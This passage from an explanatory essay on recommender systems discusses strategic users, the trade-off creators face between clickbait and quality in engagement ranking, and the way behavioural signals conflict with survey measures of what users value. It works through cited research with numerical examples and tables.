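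This experiment loses few views because the page has two places. With only one place, the platform would have to show astronomy to 900 people who don't want it. If 80% of users would watch a single popular video, the test would lose 705 views, and the platform would need about 50 later visits to recover them. With two places, a platform that plans a few visits ahead can come close to the best possible result on both views and value.

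The example assumes, however, that people choose what is best for them, whereas an impulsive user may pick the gossip video beside the astronomy one. It also assumes that the platform suspects some users would get ten units from astronomy. The platform can't learn this from views, since a 95% chance of watching is only slightly higher than an 85% chance. It would need surveys or some other source to learn which minority interests matter a great deal to those who have them.

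### Users who know the system is learning

All these methods assume that a user responds only to the item in front of her. But people know that platforms learn from what they do. Someone may skip a video she would enjoy to avoid being shown many more like it.

In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) report from a large online survey that people choose content partly to influence later recommendations. They model this as a two-stage game. The platform first commits to a rule for turning early choices into later recommendations. New users then choose what to watch or play, knowing that the platform will draw conclusions from their choices.

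Suppose a jazz lover has just joined a music service. The first page offers a pop hit that is worth 3 to her today and a jazz track worth 2. If she plays the hit, the service will assume she is a typical pop listener and send her twenty tracks worth 1 each. If she plays the jazz track, it will send her twenty tracks worth 2 each. She gives up 1 now to gain 20 later, so she plays the jazz track. The service gets her broad taste right, but it wrongly records that she likes the jazz track better than the hit.

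People with unusual tastes have the most to lose if the service mistakes them for typical listeners. Caltech's summary of the research lists three remedies, which are meant to improve recommendations both on average and for minority groups. The service can use existing knowledge of how tastes are distributed. It can start with content that is fairly personal but still likely to please. Or it can tell users that it won't infer their tastes from content nearly everyone likes, so that a jazz lover can play a hit song without being taken for a typical listener.

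*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a longer relationship between a platform and a user. The platform announces its algorithm, and the user then chooses the behavior that gives her the best recommendations in the long run. The platform updates its beliefs about her by Bayes' rule after every action. Because she cares about which recommendations she eventually gets and not how soon she gets them, the platform can't prevent her strategic behavior by waiting before it uses new data.

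They find that strategic behaviour by users can help a platform at first. If the user and the platform want similar things and the algorithm stays the same, her deliberate choices give the platform information it would otherwise miss. The harm comes when the platform uses the data for anything else, because her clicks were a response to the old algorithm and don't show what she would do under a new one. Even switching to a richer model of users, which normally improves predictions, can leave the platform worse off.

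Collecting subtler signals may not help either. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that notices people are careful with the "like" button and starts measuring how long they pause on each post. Once users find out, they scroll carefully too. The researchers recommend that platforms make such caution unnecessary. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users have no reason to behave strategically and can count on a minimum benefit. Platforms could move towards this by offering users a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback.

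*A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation* gives the example of a viewer who prefers horror films in one mood and comedies in another. She stops giving feedback when she is in the less common mood to avoid confusing the system, so the platform never learns what to show her on those days.

The weakest assumption in Cen and colleagues' model is that users know exactly how the algorithm works. The researchers accept that this is unrealistic but think mistaken beliefs would worsen the distortion. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which more than half of users consciously behaved strategically. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, likewise found that people choose among kinds of feedback to shape their feeds, though its recruitment may have favored educated people who use these platforms heavily.

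This research suggests that clicks can reflect considered judgment as well as impulse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals mostly reflect fast, reactive processes, especially where many people act quickly. But someone who refuses to click on a scandal because she doesn't want to see more scandals is acting on a considered preference, much as she would when answering a survey. The same person may choose carefully when she sets up a music service and scroll without thinking late at night. A platform that treated all her clicks as impulsive would disregard some of her deliberate choices.

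Users can also answer surveys strategically. A user who believes her answer will change her feed may give a decent video a low rating to avoid seeing more like it. She has less reason to do this when the platform trains one model on thousands of answers, because her own answer then has little effect on what she sees.

### Creators who choose between clickbait and quality

Creators also respond to the ranking, and they can do more about it than any single viewer. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for the platform's recommendations. Each can put effort into quality, which users like, or into tricks such as sensational headlines, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users won't consume content that leaves them worse off than doing something else, which limits how much creators can rely on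 tricks.

In one version of the model, engagement is quality plus tricks, and the user's benefit is 1 plus quality minus tricks. The 1 is the benefit of a plain post that took no effort. The example assumes that each unit of quality takes the creator 1 unit of effort and that the creator puts in 0.6 units in total, except in the last row, where the platform picks at random and creators therefore put in none.

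| Ranking | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks are free | 0.60 | 1.60 | 2.20 | 0 |
| By engagement, a unit of tricks costs 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.91 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendations whenever all users tolerate tricks equally and a plain post is worth something to them. In that case, creators add tricks until the user is about to leave, so she gains nothing from the quality they produce. When users differ in their tolerance, engagement ranking sometimes leaves them better off than random recommendations and sometimes worse off.

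In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, higher quality lets a creator use more tricks before the user leaves, so the best content also has the most clickbait. They looked for this pattern in data from the 2023 audit of Twitter, using likes to measure quality and the author's anger to measure tricks. In the ranked feed, the correlation was 0.13 overall, 0.09 among political tweets and 0.05 among the rest. These correlations are small, and likes are a poor measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. If anger makes people press "like", the same correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than others.

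The table also shows that quality falls when tricks take more effort. Creators have to match their rivals' tricks, so they have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, because creators would waste less effort working out what the algorithm rewards. But publication wouldn't help users in this example. Quality would rise from 0.45 to 0.60, but tricks would rise by the same amount, so the user's benefit would stay at zero.

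Engagement ranking can produce less engagement than quality ranking when users differ greatly in how much clickbait they tolerate. A headline sensational enough for the most tolerant readers drives the others away, so each creator aims at one group and invests little because she can win only a small part of the audience. Under quality ranking, one good article can win everybody. In an extreme case with ten such groups and free tricks, the average quality of what people consume is at most 0.1 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking. If all users are alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking, as in the table.

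The model's weakest assumption is that users recognize tricks before they consume anything. Clickbait works because users often don't, as YouTube found when it ranked videos by clicks. Users who discover a trick only afterwards can end up worse off than if they had stayed away, at least until they learn to distrust the platform, so the model may understate the short-run harm to users. It also assumes that creators care only about being shown, although many have standards or a reputation to protect.

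### One viewer and four measures

These approaches would lead a platform to collect different data, which can conflict for the same person. For example, a woman might watch celebrity gossip every night and regret it every morning.

| What the platform measures | What it finds | What it would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| An anchor such as "See less often" | She lingers over the videos and never presses the button | She values them |
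| Return visits | She has come back nightly for months | She values them |
| Choices from a varied page | She picks gossip over the astronomy video beside it | She values it more than astronomy |
| Survey answers | She wishes she had gone to bed | She doesn't value them |

The first three measures agree because they all record behaviour that her habit affects. Adding more behavioural signals would make the platform more confident without making it right. If she behaved strategically, she would press the button or refuse the gossip, and the behavioural measures would then be closer to her answer.

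One weakness of surveys is that they depend on people replying. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that sends news recommendations to volunteers. The POPROX researchers value surveys partly because surveys can reach "passive" users, who give few other signs of whether they are satisfied. The researchers kept the weekly questionnaire short and rotated its topics over five weeks, but very few of the unpaid users responded.

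A platform could combine the methods by using survey answers to set the value it assigns to each behavior. For replies, it could ask a random sample of people who have just replied to a post whether they were glad to see it. If 60% say yes, it would assign a reply a value of 0.6. The platform would still have to assume that people who answer the survey resemble those who don't, but it would no longer have to assume that nobody values a random notification, or that people who argue are as likely to complain as anyone else.

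A commercial platform may not want the most accurate measure of what users value. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a video platform with more than 400 million daily users, whose revenue depends on how much people use the app and whose business goals determine its ranking weights. Return visits suit such a company as a measure because it profits from all of them, including habitual ones. If it showed less gossip in response to a survey, it might lose money. In Shirali's model, where the platform optimizes only for engagement, users have to correct their recommendations themselves by refusing what they don't want more of.

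Immorlica and colleagues give a company that wants engagement a reason to ask users about quality. If its audience varies enough, using even sparse and noisy ratings in its ranking might lead creators to make better content and so increase engagement. An ordinary launch test wouldn't reveal this, because creators won't change their videos to suit the few users who have the new ranking.
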